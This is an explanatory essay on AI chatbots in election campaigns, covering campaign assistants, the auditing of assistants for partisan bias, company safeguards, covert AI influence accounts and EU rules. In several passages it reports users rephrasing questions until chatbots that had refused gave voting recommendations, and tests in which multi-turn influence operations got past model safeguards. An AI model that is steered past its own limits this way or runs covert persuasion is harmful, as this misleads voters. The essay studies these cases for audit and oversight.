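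Both accounts of the party are sympathetic and rely heavily on Anno's own statements. He acknowledged that the people who use his tools may not be typical and that the AI may misrepresent what they say, so he doesn't treat the results as votes. He uses them to learn the range of views, and he decides what goes into the manifesto. In Taiwan, use of a government consultation platform called Join shrank after its best-known champion, the minister Audrey Tang, left office. Anno concluded from this that people tire of such platforms unless they see political action follow from their contributions.

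### An AI version of a British MP

Mark Sewards, the MP for Leeds South West and Morley, launched an AI version of himself in August 2025. Neural Voice, a company in his constituency, built "AI Mark" for free from his speeches in Parliament, social media posts and past correspondence with constituents, according to West Leeds Dispatch's *Mark Sewards MP halts AI ‘robo MP’ experiment* (2025). In *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, Sewards says he saw it as a "clever voicemail" that would answer questions while his office was closed.

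Sewards's chatbot, AI Mark, had thousands of conversations. Constituents asked it about potholes, street lighting and housing. Sewards read every transcript so that his office wouldn't miss a question, but he mentions no position that he changed as a result.

That isn't a serious criticism, because someone who reports a pothole wants it repaired, not a new policy. A better measure of responsiveness for such a service is how many of the reported problems the office fixed, but Sewards gives no figure for that. His account also doesn't suggest that AI Mark tried to change anyone's views. The service is an example of neither responsiveness on policy nor control over citizens.

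The transcripts would have been a poor guide to local opinion. Most of the traffic came from social media, and some people spent hours trying to break the system. A person from Ukraine held long conversations trying to get it to support various repressive regimes. If the office had counted topics without checking who was writing, it might have mistaken foreign policy for a pressing concern among people in Leeds.

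Sewards found that loose restrictions made conversations more useful but raised the risk that AI Mark would write dating profiles on request. He eventually restricted it so tightly that it responded only to key phrases. The bot saved him no time, and by mid-December he had retired it.

Neural Voice had earlier promised far more when it put forward a candidate called AI Steve at the 2024 general election. Constituents would propose and vote on what AI Steve should do, and the company's chairman, Steve Endacott, would carry out their decisions in Parliament, according to The Independent. In principle, this is close to complete responsiveness, though Pitkin would object that it reduces the representative to a messenger. Endacott lost, so it is unknown whether he would have followed a vote he disagreed with.

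### American campaign assistants

In the United States, campaigns mostly use the record of these conversations to persuade voters. NPR reports that campaigns use bots to find out what each voter wants, and that this information shapes their later messages. This is crafted talk based on conversations instead of polls. Because the assistant stores each voter's own words, the campaign can write to a woman worried about hospitals in language close to hers without changing its health policy.

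Ace Parsi told CBS News that he wanted West Virginia voters to feel heard, and he may well have listened to them. But a campaign can make voters feel heard without changing anything, so that feeling is weak evidence of responsiveness. No published report seems to name a policy that an American campaign changed because of what voters told its AI. That is only weak evidence that campaigns are unresponsive, because the vendors' clients avoid publicity and candidates rarely announce that they have changed their minds.

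Defend Our Courts, the operator in Wisconsin, had little policy to change in response to voters because it did not control Chris Taylor's positions. Nor should voters want a judge to decide cases according to their text messages. The group could answer questions accurately and pass on common concerns, but it could not offer voters influence over her decisions. An outside group that invites people to "share their views" should tell them what, if anything, it can do with those views.

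### How persuasion spoils the record

A campaign that sincerely wants to respond can still mislead itself if its assistant listens and argues in the same conversation. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people who talk to the Reyes assistant favour a rent cap when they start. The assistant argues for the cap and raises support by 10 percentage points. If the software labels people by what they say at the end, the campaign's report will show

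40% + 10 points = 50%.

The campaign announces that half the voters it heard from want a rent cap and describes this as voter demand, even though it persuaded 100 of the 500 supporters with its own argument.

The result depends on which side the assistant takes. If an opponent's equally persuasive assistant talked to the same people, it would find much less support.

| What the assistant does | Support at the end |
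| --- | --- |
| Asks for views and doesn't argue | 40% |
| Argues for the cap | 50% |
| Argues against the cap | 30% |

The error therefore always favours what the operator already believed. Each campaign would find its platform confirmed, and staff who never saw the system prompt might sincerely take this as proof that the candidate was in touch with the public. The assistant can also distort the ranking of voters' concerns. If it mentions the hospital in every conversation, many people will say something about the hospital, and health care will move up the list.

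The extra support may not last either. If 36–42% of the change remains after a month, as in the British research on policy opinions, support among these people would fall back to about 44%, and Reyes could introduce a bill to meet demand that has partly disappeared.

The 50% is a poor guide to what an informed public would want, because it measures opinion after people heard only one side's case. If they had heard both sides, there would be a good argument for treating it as the better figure, since it would show what people think once they have heard the facts. The 50% is still useful to a campaign that wants to know how well its case works.

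Recording views at the right moment still leaves the problem of who replies. Suppose that 25% of the 99,000 people who ignored the text favour the cap. Support across the whole list is then

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 25% ≈ 25%,

far below even the honest figure of 40%. To find that out, the campaign needs a survey of a random sample. The conversations are better for learning why people hold their views and what the campaign has overlooked, which is close to how Anno says he uses his.

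### Keeping the record clean

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to ask everyone the same neutral question before it mentions Reyes's position, and for the software to store the answer where nothing said later can overwrite it. If someone opens by asking about Reyes's view of the rent cap, the assistant can ask for that person's view first, or answer and record that their reply came after the campaign's argument. Any published figure should use only answers given before the argument. The opening text names Reyes, so some people may still say what they think her campaign wants to hear.

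A stronger remedy is to use separate assistants for interviewing people and persuading them. The interviewer has no goal of winning support, no campaign arguments in its system prompt and no way to pass private remarks to the other assistant, which has its own phone number and makes the case for Reyes. This will annoy people who want answers from the interviewer, so after recording their views, it should be able to tell them where to find Reyes's position.

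A campaign that separates interviewing from persuasion loses fewer votes than it might fear. If the Reyes campaign randomly sends 500 of its 1,000 repliers to the interviewer and the other 500 to the persuader, it gives up 500 persuasive conversations, or 15 votes at the 3-point effect assumed earlier. It gets an estimate of support that its own argument hasn't influenced, 40% give or take 4.3 points. Comparing the two groups also shows roughly how much the persuader distorts the record. A 10-point gap would be uncertain by about 6 points either way, which is enough to show that the distortion is real but not its exact size.

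An interviewer can still lead people through its choice of questions and follow-ups. A reviewer can check for this by comparing interviews with people on opposite sides of an issue, and outsiders can do the same if the campaign publishes the interviews, as Team Mirai has. Before publishing, the campaign would need the interviewees' permission and would have to remove details that identify them.

A campaign that can't do any of this can at least report both numbers. It could truthfully say "40% favoured a rent cap before we made our case, and 50% did afterwards", and let readers decide which figure matters.

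### Should leaders shape opinion?

People often admire leaders for changing minds, but the direction-of-change test seems to treat politicians who do so as suspect. Jacobs and Shapiro accept that leaders must sometimes act without public guidance or even against public opinion. Their examples are Franklin Roosevelt's arming of merchant ships before the United States entered the Second World War and Richard Nixon's opening to China. *Do politicians pander?* adds that voters may know very little about policy and that their wishes can conflict. If voters tell an assistant that they want lower taxes, better hospitals and less borrowing, no platform can give them all three.

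Disch's argument also applies to the 40% who favoured the rent cap before the conversation. Others shaped their opinion too, perhaps a landlord, a newspaper or an earlier campaign. If nobody's preferences are free of outside influence, it looks arbitrary to treat the 40% as genuine and the 50% as corrupted.

The calculation doesn't require the 40% to be free of influence, though. A campaign consults voters to learn something it doesn't already know, and from the extra 10 points it learns only about its own argument. The 40% is useful because it comes from outside the campaign, however people arrived at their views.

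The larger objection is right that influencing citizens is a normal part of representation, but not all influence is alike. Leaders can change minds by fair means or by the guilt trips and false friendship described in the section on manipulation. Influence also differs in whether citizens can hear the other side, object, join others who object, and vote the politician out at the next election. Roosevelt and Nixon had to defend their decisions in public afterwards. Jacobs and Shapiro object mainly to politicians who ignore public opinion on a growing list of policies and give no explicit justification.

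In one respect, private conversations with an AI make it harder for voters to answer back. At a public meeting, everyone hears an objection and sees how the candidate handles it. In a text thread, a voter who spots a flaw in the rent cap gets a fluent answer and never learns that others raised the same point. Dahl's conditions include citizens expressing their preferences to each other as well as to the government, and acting together. A campaign assistant can collect thousands of objections without helping the objectors find out about each other. Publishing the objections would restore part of what a public meeting provides.

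With this correction, a campaign can change people's minds and still pass the test. The warning sign is a campaign that shifts voters' views on many issues without changing its own positions in response, especially if nobody in the campaign can say what voters would have had to tell the assistant to change the candidate's position.

### The same conversations, two campaigns

Suppose the Reyes assistant asks each of the 1,000 people about the rent cap before arguing for it, and 180 of them say that builders will stop building. The assistant tells them accurately what happened when a nearby city adopted a cap, then argues for Reyes's version. Here are two things the campaign could do next.

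| | Policy staff use the record | Only advertising staff use the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy | The cap now exempts buildings less than 15 years old | The cap stays as it was |
| The wording | Still "rent cap" | "Fair rent guarantee" |
| What the campaign publishes | Support before and after its argument, and the worry about building | "Half of voters want a cap" |
| What the 180 receive | A description of the change and an explanation of what Reyes kept | A message about fairness that doesn't mention building |

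The transcripts are identical, so a reviewer who reads nothing else can't tell which campaign produced them. The evidence is in dated copies of the platform, the list of staff who opened the record, and the later messages to the 180. The reviewer should also ask a policy adviser why the exemption appeared, because Reyes might have planned it before anyone texted.

The exemption might be bad policy, and Reyes could reasonably have decided against it. If she had kept the cap unchanged, published the worry and told the 180 why she disagreed, they could still have disputed her reasons before they voted.

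## Auditing from outside: general assistants, company rules and covert accounts

A reviewer can learn what the Reyes campaign did with its 1,000 conversations only if the campaign shares its records. The companies behind ChatGPT and Grok seldom share theirs, and the operator of a covert account doesn't want anyone to know the account exists. But anyone can ask a general assistant questions and save the answers, and a well-planned set of questions can reveal a slant that no single user would notice.

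### What voters asked in 2026

Most of the 8% of American adults who used chatbots for election information wanted facts about candidates, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*.

| What they used the chatbot for | Share of these users |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates' positions on issues | 76% |
| Checking something they had heard or read | 71% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% |
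| Suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for | 40% |
| Registration, polling places or voting by mail | 40% |

Only 427 survey respondents were in this group, so each figure is uncertain by up to 5.7 points. Still, 40% of 8% is about 3% of adults, or more than 8 million people who wanted help choosing.

Many voters who asked a chatbot how to vote probably had to ask twice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. Claude declined, but after she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. In Georgia, ChatGPT resisted telling Chris Johnson which candidate was the most libertarian until he told it to use their voting histories. For the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice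 in run-up to election*, reporters posed as fictional Welsh voters, and all six chatbots tested eventually recommended one or two parties to at least one of these voters.

A company can truthfully say that its assistant declines to endorse candidates even though many voters still get a recommendation from it. An auditor who only asks the assistant outright for an endorsement will record a refusal and miss the recommendations it gives in response to other questions.

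### Sending matched questions

The basic method is to ask an assistant pairs of questions that differ only in the candidate's name, and compare the answers.

1. Write the questions that voters ask, including the follow-ups they try after a refusal. Add some with a known right answer, such as a registration deadline, and some that contain a false claim.
2. Ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation, because answers vary by chance. Record the date, the product, the model version and every link.
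3. Hide the candidates' names and have two people score each answer for tone, errors, omissions and sources, using rules written beforehand.
4. Repeat the same questions on a schedule and after each new version. Include some that have nothing to do with politics, to show whether a change affected everything or only political answers.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of six companies' assistants, followed much of this plan. For each state, it used 15 ordinary voter questions and five about past controversies or disputed claims, and it compared answers in English and Spanish. The largest example of repeated testing comes from 2024, when a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July to November and collected more than 16 million answers. Kulp (2025) reports that the traits the models associated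 with each candidate shifted over time, which a single-day audit would have missed.

A new account shows how an assistant answers someone with no history, but the answers a regular user gets may differ. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that another MIT project is studying this. The researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, so for now an auditor should run part of the question set from accounts with different political histories.

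### An audit with numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant treats Dana Reyes and her opponent, an invented candidate called Martin Cole, alike. The auditor writes 40 questions about each candidate and asks each one ten times. Scorers rate 60% of the answers about Reyes as favourable and 48% of those about Cole, a gap of 12 percentage points.

With 400 answers per candidate, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of about 7 points either way. That is too optimistic, because ten answers to one question tend to be alike. The auditor should work out the gap for each of the 40 questions and see how much those gaps vary. If their standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is

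30 / √40 ≈ 4.7 points,

and the 95% interval is 12 plus or minus 9.3, or 2.7 to 21.3. It excludes zero, so the assistant seems to favour Reyes.

But suppose the auditor tested four assistants on five measures: tone, length, errors, sources and refusals. That makes 20 comparisons. Even if every assistant treated the candidates identically, each comparison would have a 5% chance of looking slanted. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

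1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

An auditor who makes 20 comparisons and publishes only the most striking result will usually have a significant gap to report, even if all the gaps are due to chance. One remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 20, which raises the gap needed to about 14 points, so the 12-point gap is no longer significant. A better remedy is to write 40 new questions and repeat only the comparison that produced that gap. If the first gap was luck, there is only about a 1 in 40 chance that the second round will show a significant gap in the same direction.

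A confirmed gap may still be fair, because accurate answers about Cole will be less favourable if he has a fraud conviction. To separate the effect of party from the facts about each candidate, the auditor can give the assistant the same invented biography in every conversation, labelled with Reyes's party in half of them and Cole's in the other half. Any consistent gap then comes from the label.

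### What tests found

Assistants have become much better at basic voting facts. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Proof News, 2024) describes an expert test in which about half the answers were inaccurate. One model answered that Californians could vote by text message.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of 402 responses did. The second round used different questions and covered fewer states, so the results aren't strictly comparable. At least 79 of the 402 responses were bare lists of links, which had little content that could be wrong. With no errors in at most 323 written answers, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

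Omissions were more common. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers, but did so in 88.2% of answers to people asking for their nearest polling place.

The links appeared because Google changed its format mid-study. Before the change, 55.6% of its summaries mentioned an official state website; afterwards, none of the responses did. Spot checks on other subjects still returned written summaries, which suggests that the change was aimed at elections. When States United asked Google's AI for the reason, it mentioned making AI search more profitable, but this is weak evidence, as was Grok's explanation of its own behaviour.

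Broader political questions produced far worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The study's 90% failure rate is less informative because an answer could also fail for a partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found errors in more than a third of answers, including invented candidates and financial scandals.

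NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories from foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. An education expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students with a search engine did as well. The comparison is fair because few voters would otherwise consult an expert. Yamil Velez, who led the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, similarly told The New York Times, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their ballots.

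Tests of voting advice are the most worrying. The Dutch data protection authority gave chatbots voters' positions and asked which party fitted best. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), one of the same two parties came top in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Several other parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But a recommendation is still harder to check than a registration deadline, because the voter has to do the research she wanted to avoid.

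### Candidates who write the sources

Assistants now search the web for recent events, so candidates can change the answers assistants give by changing what they find online. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's legislature, learned that chatbots had little information about him. He used CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund launched in June 2026 to track what chatbots say about candidates. Following the tool's advice, he published questions and answers about himself on his website. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that a chatbot had recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses, but recommended Lloyd after he made the changes.

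One answer before and one after can't show that the website caused the switch. If the chatbot had picked each candidate at random half the time, this sequence would appear a quarter of the time. Lloyd would need to repeat the question many times before and after each change. It is still plausible that the website affected the answer. Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates, found that new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

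Much of this work supplies information that voters lacked. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the Denver area's transit board who found that chatbots gave confused answers about the race. He got profiles on the election site Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. Anyone who asked about the race benefited, including people who planned to vote against him.

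Lloyd's page is also fair if it is accurate, since it appears under his name and voters can read it. Publishing becomes gaming when it hides who wrote the material or is meant only for the software. Posting threads on Reddit, as CampSight advises, could be fair or unfair. A thread that Lloyd signs is campaigning, but if his staff posed as impressed shopkeepers, an assistant might report the campaign's praise as local opinion. A page of flattering text that the software can read but human visitors can't see is also gaming.

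An auditor can apply two tests. The first is whether the material would be useful and honest if only people read it. The second is whether a reader of the assistant's answer can tell that the candidate supplied the material. An answer that begins "according to Lloyd's website" passes the second test, while one that presents his claims as settled fact fails, even if Lloyd did nothing wrong. For Wikipedia, the auditor can use the public edit history to compare the date of an edit with the date an answer changed.

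A chatbot's answers can be skewed even when publishers are honest. Velez thinks current tools favour candidates who appear more in the local press and on social media. The consultancy Dewey Square found that far-right sites and sites with very poor factual standards were more open to AI tools than centre-left or highly factual ones. A chatbot that treated every page it found equally would therefore draw on an unbalanced selection.

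### What the companies promise and test

The main AI companies differ over whether a campaign may use their models. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and accepts no political adverts in this election cycle. He adds that its formal policy rules out all political campaigning. An assistant that texts 100,000 voters would probably break either version. OpenAI enforced an earlier ban in 2024, when it cut off the developer of the bot imitating Dean Phillips. That bot was open to the public, but outsiders can't easily tell which model a texting vendor uses.

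Anthropic forbids deceptive campaigns and fake content meant to influence politics, but treats writing campaign material as legitimate. Bernard found that Google's elections page stresses links to official sources and doesn't discuss political bias. He also found no clear election policy at xAI, the maker of Grok.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives the most detailed test results, for two of its models.

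| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handedness towards opposing political views | 95% | 96% |
| Appropriate response to 600 election requests, half harmful and half legitimate | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate response in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |

The even-handedness test compares how the model treats prompts from different political sides. A long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score poorly. The score measures equal treatment, so a model that gave equally thorough and equally wrong answers about both parties could do well. The 600 requests check whether the model helps with election misinformation and whether it refuses ordinary campaign work.

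The simulated operations spread a harmful project over several turns, as a real operator might. Even if a model scores 90%, a user who keeps trying could get past it. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. In practice attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic adds monitoring that might catch a persistent user. The company also tested whether its models could run an influence campaign without human prompting. The newest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half, though Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction.

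Tests like these are useful, and Anthropic published its even-handedness method and questions so that others can repeat its test. But the company chose the questions, decided what counted as appropriate and picked which results to release. Publishing the questions also lets any developer train a model to do well on them, so outside auditors should keep some of their own questions private.

A company's test also can't show how a model behaves after somebody changes its instructions. A good score before launch would not have revealed the change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025. A campaign assistant that a vendor builds on the tested model needs its own audit, because the company's test doesn't cover the assistant's goal and source material.

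### Covert accounts

Matched questions are of little use against covert accounts, because an outsider rarely knows which accounts to question. AI companies can instead look for operators who ask their models to write the posts. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag suspicious use and a team of investigators to follow up. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and influence operations are one of seven kinds of harm included. Across all seven, the people behind the misuse include suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

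Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical, so they can't show how common covert accounts are. OpenAI publishes regular reports of the same kind. Bernard notes that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations mentioned none that used Google's own AI products. Google may have found none, or it may have left them out. An operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers won't show up in any company's usage records.

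These companies also can't easily measure reach, because they can see what a model wrote but the social network has the data on who saw it. Many posts show effort by the operator, and even many views are little evidence of persuasion. Replies and shares from people with no link to the operation would be better evidence. The Zurich team's Reddit accounts are a rare case in which outsiders could examine covert AI conversations in detail, and they could do so only because the forum's moderators released the comments.

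People who search for covert accounts on their own run a high risk of false alarms. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are covert, and a detection tool catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of real people. It will flag 90 covert accounts and 495 real people, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are covert. A journalist who published the list would mostly be accusing innocent users. A flag is a reason to look for other evidence, such as incompatible life stories posted from one account, and to ask the platform, which can check whether accounts share a login or a device.

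### The EU's high-risk class

European regulators will eventually be able to demand some of the records that outsiders now lack. The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. This classification is separate from the ban on manipulative techniques and applies even to a system that uses only fair arguments.

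The class leaves out systems whose output voters don't directly encounter, such as software for organising a campaign. A general exemption also covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only polish work a person has already done, but it doesn't apply to systems that profile people. If an assistant labels a voter "weak supporter, worried about hospitals", that would almost certainly count as profiling.

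| System | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Assistant that texts voters to win their support | Yes |
| Software that plans canvassers' routes | No, because voters don't encounter its output |
| Tool that corrects the grammar of a volunteer's message | Probably not, if it doesn't profile anyone |
| General assistant that answers a question about an election | Probably not, because its maker doesn't intend it to influence votes |
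| The same assistant, after a party instructs it to win votes | Yes, and the party may take on the provider's duties |

The provider of a high-risk system has to assess and reduce its risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, make human oversight possible and ensure the system is suitably accurate. An auditor with access to those logs could draw a random sample of conversations instead of guessing from outside. Covert operators would also fall into the high-risk class, but they are unlikely to provide any documentation.

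These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this class. A party that uses such an assistant in France's spring 2027 presidential election will not yet have to meet them.
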